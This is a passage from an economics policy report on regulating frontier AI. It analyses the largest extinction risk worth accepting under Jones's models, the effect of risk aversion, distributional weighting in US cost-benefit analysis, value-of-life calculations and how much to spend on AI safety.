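| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

At η = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1% here and 14% in the one-off version. The figure is lower here because ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of the discounted gap between today's well-being and the ceiling even without AI. An analyst who assumes no growth without AI will therefore accept about twice as much risk as one who assumes 2% growth. When η is 1 or below, the cut-off for infinite consumption is 100%. Jones finds this result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher η.

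Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than infinite wealth does, because extra consumption adds less and less utility, while in the model a second century of life is worth as much as the first. In the one-off version with η = 2, doubling everyone's lifespan without discounting raises utility from 6.9 to 13.8 and the cut-off from 13% to about 57%. The cut-off would be 50% even if consumption didn't rise at all. Discounting reduces the effect. With a death rate of 1% and a discount rate of 1%, a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises that by a third, to 1/0.015 ≈ 67, which by itself justifies a 25% risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives the same 25% for the published article at η = 3, but 2% or less at η = 2 or 3 if AI brings only growth.

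Someone who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 points, the cut-off for infinite consumption at η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, partly because births continue at the same rate and the population therefore grows faster for ever. In a version where the same number of people are born each year, Jones finds that a doubled lifespan justifies a 50% risk.

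These cut-offs need careful handling in a debate about regulation because they compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, like the choice of a patient who must have a dangerous operation today or not at all. (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the same analogy but lets the patient wait for a better surgeon.) A 57% cut-off for AI that doubles lifespans gives almost no reason to reject a 90-day wait, which would only postpone the longer lives. The cut-offs also depend on lifespans being certain to double if humanity survives. If the chance were only 50%, the 57% cut-off would fall to about 42%.

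### One number with three jobs

In these models, the same parameter, η, measures how much people dislike gambles with their consumption, how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one and, in the Ramsey formula, how much people dislike uneven consumption over time.

None of these is an attitude to extinction. In the one-off formula, η matters only because it determines how much better life becomes at ten times the consumption. The formula adds no penalty for the gamble itself, so a 10% chance of extinction reduces expected well-being by exactly ten times as much as a 1% chance. "Risk aversion" is therefore a slightly misleading name for η, and "diminishing value of wealth" would be closer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a model with a single parameter assumes that people who like smooth consumption would also be prudent about extinction, which is not obvious.

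Economists can separate attitudes to risk and to time with preferences named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Let V be a person's well-being from now on, measured in units of consumption. Then

V = [(1 − β)c^(1−ρ) + βM^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), where M = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

V′ is the person's uncertain well-being from next year on, and E is the average over its possible outcomes. M is the certain amount the person values as much as V′. β is the weight on the future, ρ measures dislike of uneven consumption over time, and γ measures dislike of risk. If γ = ρ, the formula gives the same choices as the standard model with η set to that same value.

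To apply the idea to the one-off gamble, keep u as it is and add a separate aversion to risk by raising well-being to a power s below 1. The cut-off becomes

p* = 1 − (u(1)/u(k))^s.

With s = ½, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a 15% risk at η = 1 instead of 28%, and about 7% at η = 2 instead of 13%. As s approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk for any finite rise in consumption, even at η = 1, where well-being can grow without limit. A planner can thus be very careful about extinction without believing that great wealth is nearly worthless. A planner can also believe that great wealth is nearly worthless and still be less careful about extinction, because s above 1 would raise the acceptable risk in every case.

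Estimates of η depend on which attitude the researcher measured. Raj Chetty showed in 2006 that how people's working hours respond to wages implies an η below 2. Robert Hall's 1988 study of how saving responds to interest rates implies an η nearer 10, because it found that people hardly shift consumption between years. Finance economists who use Epstein-Zin preferences often follow a 2004 model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, with a γ of 10 and a ρ of about two-thirds, because those values help explain share prices. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses η values from 0.7 to 2 and favors those above 1.

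A range of 1 to 2 for η is reasonable for ordinary choices about work and spending, and the one-off cut-off already varies from 13% to 28% across that range. Nobody has estimated s, the extra aversion to extinction, from behaviour, because people make no choices that would reveal it. People may also dislike not knowing the odds (ambiguity aversion), which η doesn't capture either.

### Whose attitude to risk should the planner adopt?

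Jones's planner treats extinction just as an individual treats death. A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi supports this approach. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if individuals and the planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The planner's attitude to risk then comes entirely from those utilities.

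Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between a 10% chance of human extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces a 10% risk of death either way. Many people think extinction is much worse. If 10% of people died, the survivors could still have children and carry on what the dead had started. Growiec and Prettner (2025) formalize part of this point by showing that reproduction can hedge against individual deaths but not against extinction. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule out the view that extinction is much worse, because it covers only the people whose preferences the planner adds up. A planner who also counts people not yet born has a reason to treat the two cases differently, and Jones thinks such a planner might choose lower cut-offs.

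The acceptable risk also differs between people. Suppose everyone has η = 2 and AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten. A person with half the average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 26%, and a person with twice the average only 6.5%, because the richer person has less to gain and more to lose. Jones draws the same conclusion about poor and rich countries. If the planner cares most about whoever benefits least, in the tradition of John Rawls, then the most cautious person decides for everybody, according to *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021). One citizen with η = 3 would then limit everyone to a 7.6% risk, even if all the others had η = 1 and would have accepted 28%.

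SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones worries entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that competition may push company heads and political leaders to gamble on everyone's behalf. This supports using the public's η when analyzing an AI rule, because developers' willingness to proceed is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it.

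### Can society spread the risk?

Governments have a reasonable argument for ignoring risk aversion in ordinary projects. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed that when a government spreads a project's gains and losses over enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk shrinks towards zero, so analysts can use the average outcome.

Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining or losing $300 million. If 30,000 people with $50,000 each share it equally, each stands to win or lose $10,000. At η = 2, each would pay $2,000 to avoid the gamble, or $60 million in total. If 300 million such people share it, each stands to win or lose $1, and together they would pay only about $6,000. The amount each person would pay falls with the square of the number of people, so the total falls even though more people are paying.

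Arrow and Lind's argument requires that each person's stake shrink as more people share the project, and that the project not do badly at the same time as the rest of the economy. A risk of extinction meets neither condition. If 300 million people face a 5% chance of extinction, each of them faces a 5% chance of dying, and adding more people doesn't reduce that chance. Extinction would also eliminate every other source of income, leaving nothing to offset the loss. The argument does apply to the compliance costs of an AI rule, which is another asymmetry between the rule's costs and benefits.

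People can hedge some economic risks from AI. For example, a worker who fears losing their job to AI could buy shares in AI companies, which would rise if that happened. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) calculates what such insurance would be worth to investors. With a 0.5% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares would sell for about 15.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares for about 11 times. The premium on AI shares shrinks as extinction becomes more likely, because extinction would leave no investors to receive the gains.

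### What happens when critics change the model

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* assumes, for simplicity, that growth stops when society switches the AI off. Tom Houlden's extension lets consumption keep growing at 2% without AI and spreads the risk over time. With η close to 1, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%. At higher η the change is small, because society would stop early in either case.

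Houlden also tries a six-month pause that permanently lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, in a world where AI brings 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and, in addition, either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The gain is then as much as 3.27% of the value of the future. It may seem odd that the less risk-averse society is the one that wants the pause. It plans to run the AI for much longer afterwards, so it gets more use out of each reduction in the yearly risk. (Houlden later found an error in a further calculation, of the best length for a pause, so only the six-month results are reliable.)

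Jones lets AI lower the death rate but leaves the birth rate unchanged. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by a pseudonymous critic, lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2%, which increases the acceptable risk from Jones's 30% to 52%. If growth were slightly faster still, practically any risk would be acceptable, because the model treats twice as many people as twice as good. The critic then gives each additional person less value than the last, as with additional consumption. The acceptable risk is 36% if the value of population grows logarithmically and 8% if it has a ceiling. The 8% depends on starting the curve at today's population. Extra people then add almost nothing, so the result is close to that of a calculation that ignores them.

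A high η lowers the cut-off for acceptable risk, but gains outside the model could raise it. Someone with unlimited money in 1800 couldn't buy an antibiotic, and Houlden notes that new products might raise the ceiling on well-being. At η = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption alone gives a cut-off of 13%. If AI also raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cut-off would be 24%. This may be the most serious objection to the small numbers in Jones's tables, because the ceiling of 7 comes from what people pay for safety when they choose among today's goods. But non-monetary losses count too. If people survived but lost their purpose or their political freedom, their well-being would be lower, and at η = 2 a loss of 0.9 would cancel the whole gain from a tenfold rise in consumption.

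### When risk aversion favours AI

So far a higher η has always meant less tolerance for AI, but this depends on AI being the only danger. If AI also protects people against other disasters, it works partly as insurance, which people with a higher η value more.

Suppose AI brings no growth, but the world without it has a 20% chance of a pandemic or war that permanently halves consumption, and AI would prevent it. Well-being after the disaster is 5.3 at η = 1, 5 at η = 2 and 4.5 at η = 3. The largest acceptable extinction risk from AI is then 2.3%, 3.3% and 5%, so it rises with η. If AI also multiplies consumption by ten, the figures become 29%, 16% and 12%. Acceptable risk again falls as η rises, but the gap between more and less risk-averse societies is smaller than it would be without the risk of disaster.

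The other dangers may themselves threaten extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) object to treating a halt in technology as safe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays at 0.1% forever, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and no chance of lasting indefinitely. If faster progress doubled the danger for a century and then eliminated it, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. In their model, a higher η helps bring about that safer future. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety, and the yearly risk rises at first and then falls. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

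They acknowledge that the result requires the world to eventually become safe, and an acceleration to speed up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. It may also fail if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it, since running an experiment earlier doesn't make it safer. A race to build more capable AI could speed up dangerous technologies without the protective ones, and the development itself could be dangerous. Faster vaccine development would avoid both problems more easily, and a pause on frontier models needn't stop it unless the vaccine researchers depend on those models.

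## Who bears the costs and gains, and should the analysis weight them?

AI almost certainly wouldn't make everyone richer by the same proportion, although the formulas for acceptable risk assumed it would. A rule that slowed AI down wouldn't cost everyone the same either. The standard test counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Distributional weights, which are larger for poorer people, can turn a large AI rule's net loss into a net gain, or the reverse.

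### Who would pay for a pause, and who would gain?

Agencies seldom work out who bears the cost of even an ordinary rule. *Updating Circular A-4* (McKenney, 2023) cites a study of 24 major environmental, health and safety rules from the Obama years, none of which had a full quantitative analysis of distribution. A later study of 15 rules from the first 18 months of the Biden administration found little improvement. For a waiting period or a pause on frontier AI, it is easier to identify which groups would bear the costs than to estimate how much each would bear.

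| Group | Likely effect of the rule | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of AI companies and chip-makers | Lower or later profits | Mostly well above the median income |
| Users | Later or dearer services | All incomes |
| Workers whom AI would make more productive | Later pay rises | Depends on the job |
| Smaller AI developers | Compliance costs, or a chance to catch up | Owners mostly above the median |
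| Patients waiting for treatments | Later cures | All incomes, poor health |
| Workers whom AI would displace | More time in their present jobs | Depends on the job |
| Everyone exposed to accidents | Lower risk | All incomes |
| People abroad | Lower risk, but later benefits | Mostly below the US median |
| Later generations | Better odds of being born, but a later start on growth | Probably richer than people now |

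Many people belong in several rows. A nurse might own AI shares through her pension fund, use a chatbot at work, need a new drug and face the same risk of an accident as everyone else. The analyst has to add up all the effects on her to decide whether she gains or loses overall.

The company that first pays a cost may pass it on. OMB (2023) quotes Cordes, who notes that when a rule makes producers cut carbon emissions, workers may bear the cost through lower wages, or consumers may bear it through higher prices. If every frontier developer had to wait 90 days, all of them could charge more for existing models, and users would bear part of the cost. If only American developers had to wait and customers could switch to foreign models, American shareholders would bear most of it.

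### Would slower development favour the leading companies?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would help his own company even though they would bind it. New companies would struggle to pay for compliance that established ones can afford. The leading companies, which the article describes as unprofitable, could cut their spending on new models without fearing that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. Amodei also wants a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety, and the article expects this to help them act as a cartel. It compares this to the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted trade associations to keep prices high.

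The parallel shows that companies have tried to use regulation this way before, but it is not evidence about prices or new entrants in AI. One example illustrates the point about compliance costs. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, which would be 1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% for one with $500 million. A rule can exempt the smaller company while its models are well behind the frontier, but the company would then face the cost just as it became a serious competitor.

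The kind of rule also affects whether the leaders gain. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier holds the leaders back while others catch up. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would protect the leaders more, because they could keep selling their released models while nobody could train a new rival. Its ban on fine-tuning would also hurt small firms that build products on other companies' open models.

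Weighting gains and losses by income can change how a cost-benefit analysis counts higher prices. Suppose a rule lets the leading AI companies charge an extra $10 billion, their customers have the median income, and their shareholders have five times as much. In an unweighted analysis, the customers' loss and the shareholders' gain cancel out, leaving only a smaller loss because some customers stop buying. Under the weights that the White House budget office recommended in 2023, the customers' loss still counts as $10 billion but the shareholders' gain counts as only about $1 billion, which adds a net loss of about $9 billion.

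### The formula and its exponent

The formula in the 2023 circular was

weight = (median income ÷ own income)^η,

with η = 1.4 and income measured after taxes and transfers. The weight is the value of an extra dollar to the person divided by its value to someone at the median income, so a weighted total is in dollars to a person at the median. Until the circular's withdrawal in 2025, agencies that used weights had to show the unweighted result as well.

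In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, Viscusi (2024) calculates the weights for a median household income of $75,000. The last column below gives his rounded figures, and the middle column shows what the weights would be with η = 1.

| Household income | Weight at η = 1 | Weight at η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| $75,000 | 1 | 1 |
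| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| $400,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

OMB based its η of 1.4 on 1,636 estimates from 158 studies of how people save, work, take risks, pay for safety and report their own happiness. The pooled estimate was 1.37, or 1.50 without the studies of safety. Viscusi objects that OMB didn't explain its method well enough for anyone to replicate it, and he calls the number a judgement call. Robert Farrow, a reviewer who wanted weights only in supplementary analyses, said he knew of no empirical support for an η of zero, which the unweighted sum implies.

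The British government has used income weights for about two decades. Its manual for appraising policies, the Green Book, uses an η of 1.3, according to Hemel. At that value, a dollar to someone on half the median income counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median income. At 1.4 it counts 2.6 times as much, so the choice between the two values makes little difference.

Weights matter most when a rule protects jobs. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, AI could do it for $10,000, and the worker who lost it would find another at $35,000. Delaying the change by a year saves the worker $15,000 but costs the employer's owners $40,000, so the delay fails the unweighted test by $25,000. With weights, the owners' loss counts as $4,200 if they have five times the median income. The worker's gain counts as $26,000, or nearer $34,000 if the analyst accounts for a 30% income loss being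 more than a marginal change. The delay then passes, but it fails again if competition would have forced the employer to pass the $40,000 saving on to customers with the median income.

### A rule that passes only with weights

Suppose a frontier AI rule costs $100 billion. Shareholders and others with five times the median income bear $80 billion of this, and people at the median bear the other $20 billion. The benefits are worth $80 billion, all to people at the median. Without weights, the rule loses $20 billion. With η = 1.4, each dollar lost at five times the median counts as 5^(−1.4), or about 10.5 cents, so the weighted net benefit is

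80 − (0.105 × 80 + 20) ≈ $52 billion.

Now suppose $60 billion of the cost moves from the richest group to people on half the median income, perhaps because AI would have made their food or health care cheaper. Each of those dollars counts 2.6 times, and the rule loses about $100 billion.

| Net benefit, $ billion | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer people bear most of the cost | −20 | +24 | +44 | +52 | +57 |
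| Poorer people bear most of the cost | −20 | −34 | −64 | −100 | −181 |

In the first row, the rule passes for any η above about 0.2, so the dispute over whether η is 1 or 1.4 doesn't change the result. Who pays matters much more. Moving $20 billion of the cost from the richest group to people on half the median income would eliminate the weighted gain, and for a real AI rule, nobody could confidently rule out an error of that size in estimating who pays.

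A rule like the one in the first row might also be hard to defend in court. The Supreme Court has said that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. McKenney, who favours weights, warns that opponents could use this statement against a rule whose costs exceed its benefits in ordinary dollars.

### Unequal gains lower the acceptable risk

The largest extinction risk worth accepting also depends on how AI's gains and losses are distributed. Under the formula for that risk, with η = 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, a person whose consumption AI would raise by 20% should accept a risk of at most 2.7%, while a person whose consumption would rise fiftyfold should accept up to 14%. Someone whose consumption would fall by 10% should accept no risk, and would run a 1.9% risk of death to prevent the change.

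Suppose 100 people all consume the same amount today, and AI would raise consumption by 20% for 99 of them and multiply it by 50 for the other. Average consumption would rise by 69%. An analyst who put that average into the formula would accept a risk of 6.4%, but one who added up the well-being of all 100 people would accept only 2.8%, because the fiftyfold gain is worth little more to the one person than a much smaller gain would be. With η = 1, the figures are 8.0% and 3.5%. Jones's cut-offs for AI therefore apply only if the gains are widely shared, and they could be more than double what they should be if most of the gains go to a few people.

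If the government taxed the winner and shared the gains equally without loss, all 100 people would be 69% richer and could reasonably accept the 6.4% risk. A pause and a tax on AI profits are therefore partly alternatives, because a pause reduces the risk and a tax gives more people a reason to accept it.

### Why not leave distribution to taxes?

The usual argument against distributional weights is that taxes can redistribute income with less waste. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made a version of this argument in 1979, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the best-known one in 1994.

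In a society of two people, one earns $100,000 and the other earns nothing. A 40% income tax pays for equal grants to both, which leaves them with $80,000 and $20,000. A rule costs the higher earner $16 and benefits the other by $4. Without weights, the rule has a net cost of $12. With weights based on η = 1.4, it has a net benefit equivalent to $1.70 for the poorer person, so it passes.

But a person in this society now loses $20 in net benefits by moving from no income to $100,000, as if the government had raised the income tax rate by 0.02 percentage points. The higher earner responds by earning about $10 less, so the government loses $4 in tax and each person's grant falls by $2. Counting the smaller grants, the higher earner loses $18 and the other person gains only $2, for a weighted total of −$0.59. The 2023 method left out the lost tax revenue, so it would have approved a rule that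 reduced welfare.

If an actual tax increase of 0.02% replaced the rule and the revenue were shared out, the higher earner would pay $20 and both people would receive $10. People would reduce their work by as much as before, so each grant would again fall by $2.

| | Higher earner | Lower earner |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | −$18 | +$2 |
| The tax | −$12 | +$8 |

Both people prefer the tax, which discourages work exactly as much as the rule does but doesn't waste $12. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that regulators should choose the rules with the largest unweighted net benefits and let the tax system deal with distribution.

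Viscusi makes a similar point with houses. If a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000, protecting it from a flood counts as a $116,400 benefit under the weights. Instead of spending that much on protection, the government could give the owner $70,700 in cash, and the owner and the taxpayers would each be $45,700 better off. Viscusi accepts some concern for equity and would have agencies make distributional effects more visible. According to him, all past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights. Other economists, including a group led by David Autor, supported the weights.

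Arthur Fraas and his co-authors raised more practical objections in their comments to OMB. They argued that the value of a dollar depends on more than income, since people in cold places, for example, need more money for heating. They also argued that nobody can fully verify comparisons of well-being between people, and that an incomplete analysis of who gains and loses could mislead. They would still require agencies to examine the effects on the poorest where feasible. Daniel Acland, who supports weights, replied that an analyst needs only the averages for large groups to be comparable, and that anyone who thinks a particular group differs should provide evidence.

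### Does Congress make up the difference?

The tax in the example helps the lower earner only if Congress enacts it. Matthew Adler, whom McKenney quotes, objects that the unweighted sum does not account for whether the winners have higher incomes or better health than the losers. On that view, weighting by income alone would be too crude for AI regulation, because patients waiting for a new drug are badly off whatever they earn.

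The unweighted sum would also be defensible if Congress offset every distributional shift that regulations cause, but the evidence Hemel collects is mixed. When Congress made states spend more on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, Katherine Baicker found that states took about 40 cents of each extra dollar from other welfare spending. When courts ordered states to give poorer school districts more money, Baicker and Nora Gordon found that states offset about a third of the increase. Zachary Liscow studied the same court orders and found that states raised taxes, mostly income taxes, and made no significant cuts elsewhere. Liscow considers this significant evidence against the idea that taxes undo the distributional effects of legal rules.

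Hemel points out that the weighted method rests on an equally extreme assumption, that Congress never responds. He suggests that agencies could assume a 40% offset and then test other values. In the $100 billion example, weighting adds about $72 billion to the rule's net benefit when richer people bear most of the cost. If Congress later undid 40% of that added amount, the rule would still have a net benefit of about $23 billion. Its costs would exceed its benefits only if Congress undid more than 72% of the added amount, which is well above any of these estimates.

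He also worries that liberal and conservative administrations would choose different weights, so rules might come and go with elections. This seems a serious objection for an agency regulating AI, since a safety rule that lasts four years may do little about a risk that lasts for decades. The objection applies less to a pause enacted by statute. Congress controls taxes as well as regulation, so it could put a compensating tax or benefit in the same bill, and it has less excuse than an agency for leaving distribution to someone else. As a modest first step, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) suggests that agencies work with the National Science Foundation on model analyses for different kinds of rules.

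### If AI shrinks wages

The tax argument holds only if the tax reaches the people who gain. If AI halves wages in Hemel's two-person example, the higher earner makes $50,000 from work, and the other $50,000 goes to the owners of AI, whom a tax on wages doesn't reach. At 40%, the tax raises $20,000 instead of $40,000. Hemel assumes that when the share of pay people keep after tax falls by 1%, their earnings fall by 0.3%. On that assumption, revenue from a wage tax peaks at a rate of about 77%, at which it would raise only about $29,000. Congress would have to tax profits or other income from capital to make up the rest of the $40,000.

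A fall in wages would make redistribution easier in one respect, because it would matter less that taxes and grants discourage work if few people earned much by working. A tax on the unusually large profits companies make when they face little competition might not discourage much useful activity either. But owners can avoid or delay taxes by moving companies abroad or putting off selling shares, and they might gain political influence as their share of income grew.

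Kaplow and Shavell would still be right that, if Congress can tax the owners of AI, giving people cash is better than a wasteful rule. But an analyst who ignores distribution today would be relying on a tax that doesn't yet exist. Hemel's condition that taxes are already set at the best level is also least plausible just after a large change in who earns the income. Cash can substitute for safety only when the risk is small. To accept a 20% risk of death, people would demand several times their income, which no realistic tax on AI profits could pay.

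### The same value for every life

US agencies use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone, although richer people would pay more for safety. OMB regards this as a form of weighting that agencies have practised for decades, and it told them not to weight the benefits of lower mortality a second time. That instruction is correct only if the amount people would pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the value of an extra dollar to them falls. If a person's own VSL is proportional to income^e and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to income^(−η), then e must equal η.

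Viscusi reviews the evidence and finds that it mostly doesn't. In a 2017 study, he and Clayton Masterman estimated e for the United States at 0.53 or 0.72, depending on whether they corrected for publication bias. A few studies find 1.4 or more. The table uses e = 0.6, η = 1.4 and a VSL of $14.2 million at the median income.

| Value of one death avoided, $ million | Half the median income | Median | Five times the median |
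|---|---|---|---|
| What people would pay, unweighted | 9.4 | 14.2 | 37.3 |
| What people would pay, weighted | 24.7 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| One VSL for all, unweighted | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| One VSL for all, weighted | 37.5 | 14.2 | 1.5 |

Lives count equally only in the third row. OMB took that approach to deaths but weighted the dollars people pay to prevent them, and this combination can hurt the people the weights are meant to help. Suppose a safety rule protects only people with half the median income, who also pay its cost of $6 million per death avoided. They would be willing to pay up to $9.4 million, so they would want the rule. But under OMB's method their cost is multiplied by 2.6, to $15.8 million, which exceeds the benefit of $14.2 million, so the rule fails. For people with five times the median income, a rule costing $100 million per death avoided would pass, although they would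 be willing to pay only $37.3 million.

Viscusi supports using the same value of a statistical life for everyone and opposes weighting dollars. His position has a milder version of the same problem, since it would approve a rule that makes the poorer group pay $12 million per death avoided, which is more than they think it is worth. Respecting what each group wants in every case would require valuing poor and rich lives differently, which few people would accept. For a frontier AI rule, the conflict matters less when richer shareholders pay for a reduction in risk that everyone shares, and more when poorer households pay through higher prices. In the second case, an agency should check whether those households would want the rule at that price.

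### Do people abroad count?

An accident with a frontier model might kill people in every country, and delaying the model would postpone its benefits everywhere. OMB's 2023 guidance let agencies include effects on foreigners in their main analysis in several circumstances, such as when those effects were a useful guide to harm that would reach Americans indirectly, or when counting global effects might lead other countries to adopt similar rules.

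The case for an American pause could depend on the second reason, because a pause would do much more good if other countries joined it. Business groups objected, telling OMB that other countries often prefer to benefit from American rules without acting themselves. Fraas and his co-authors wanted agencies to credit only reductions required by binding agreements. OMB answered that agencies should judge from the evidence in each case whether other countries would follow. For AI, an analyst could calculate the benefit of a pause with and without foreign participation, and show how likely participation must be for the expected benefits to exceed the costs.

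Applying weights in a global analysis would change the results greatly. At η = 1.4, a dollar to someone on a tenth of the US median income counts 25 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median. In the example where the $100 billion rule gained $52 billion, an extra cost of about $2 billion to people that poor, perhaps because medicines or better harvests arrive later, would cancel the gain. Later generations would get low weights if they are richer, for the same reason that the Ramsey formula discounts their consumption.

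The same problem arises in valuing lives abroad, because the practice of using one VSL covers only US citizens and residents. If willingness to pay rises with income at the rate in the table, a person on a tenth of the median income has a VSL of about $3.6 million. Weighting raises that to about $90 million, while applying the US figure to everyone instead gives $14.2 million.

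## What is it worth to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe?

US agencies use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for every American, so it is easy to calculate the official benefit of making human extinction less likely. With 340 million Americans and a VSL rounded down to $10 million, a disaster that killed every American would cost $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the US economy produces in a year. A rule that lowered the chance of that disaster by one in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion.

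The value of a statistical life (VSL) is not a guide to large risks, but it can be applied to a cut of one in 10,000, which is a small change for each person and about the size that researchers ask about when they estimate the VSL. The $340 billion works out to $1,000 per American. The weak point is the one in 10,000, because no agency can measure whether a rule reduces the risk by that much.

### Turning the sum round

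An agency that can't estimate the benefit can ask how large it would have to be. In a break-even analysis,

smallest worthwhile cut in risk = cost of the rule ÷ (people × VSL).

A $50 billion rule has to lower the chance that everyone dies by one in 68,000.

| Cost of the rule | Smallest worthwhile cut in the chance that all Americans die |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 in 6.8 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
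| $50 billion | 1 in 68,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 |

At the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, a rule that costs $50 billion needs to lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in 97,000 to justify its cost. Discounting raises the required reduction. If the catastrophe would come thirty years from now, the rule has to lower its chance by one in 28,000 at a 3% discount rate and one in 8,900 at 7%.

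In an October 2025 report for the research institute RAND, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger follow this logic and ask what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to AI risks to justify their costs. This approach suits a risk without statistics, because people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on whether a particular rule meets the threshold.

### How much should a country spend?

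Break-even analysis tests one rule at a time, while Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best total amount to spend. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. The comparison gave Jones the idea of treating extinction as a mortality risk to people now alive, but he doesn't rely on it, because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

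In his model, people spend part of their income on safety for a period of about ten years and consume the rest. At the end of the period comes a single chance of extinction. They choose the spending x that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV,

where y is income, V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts it for coming later. Spending n years' worth of GDP in total reduces the risk to

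p = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ].

Here p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one full year's GDP would remove. Jones sets p₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, with a VSL of $10 million, η = 2 and no weight on future generations. With these values, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for a decade.

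| Change to the inputs | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the extinction risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs in which the best amount was zero fell to 12.8%.

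These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the extinction risk from 1% to about 0.67%. But he calculates that people would pay only about 0.6 of a year's GDP for a larger reduction, of half a percentage point. Jones seems to mix units in the January 2025 draft, which he marks as preliminary. He measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as though it were one. If the formula counts all ten years, the best spending in the basic case is zero. The 15.8% would be right if the extinction risk were 10%. With a 1% risk and a future generation included, the best spending is about 5% of GDP instead of 29.5%.

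The zero is also doubtful. It comes from assuming that spending a year's GDP, some $30 trillion, lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $8.5 trillion at $10 million per American. It also depends on there being no cheap gains at the start, and safety work probably has some. Jones's quicker calculation allows for them by assuming that 1% more spending always lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The result is 1.8% of GDP, or 0.18% after the same correction, which is about $54 billion a year.

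Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones saying that even a 1% probability would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". This still holds after the correction as a claim about what safety is worth, because removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. How much it makes sense to spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

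*The Economics of p(doom)* has the same gap. It considers scenarios in which AI takes over and then either serves people well or destroys them. Growiec and Prettner find that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If that risk can't be eliminated, the planner would often prefer not to develop such AI at all. As in Jones's earlier model, the exception is when well-being can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world is massively underinvesting in AI safety research, but a high willingness to pay for safety supports that conclusion only if more research would reduce the risk.

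### A $400 billion package

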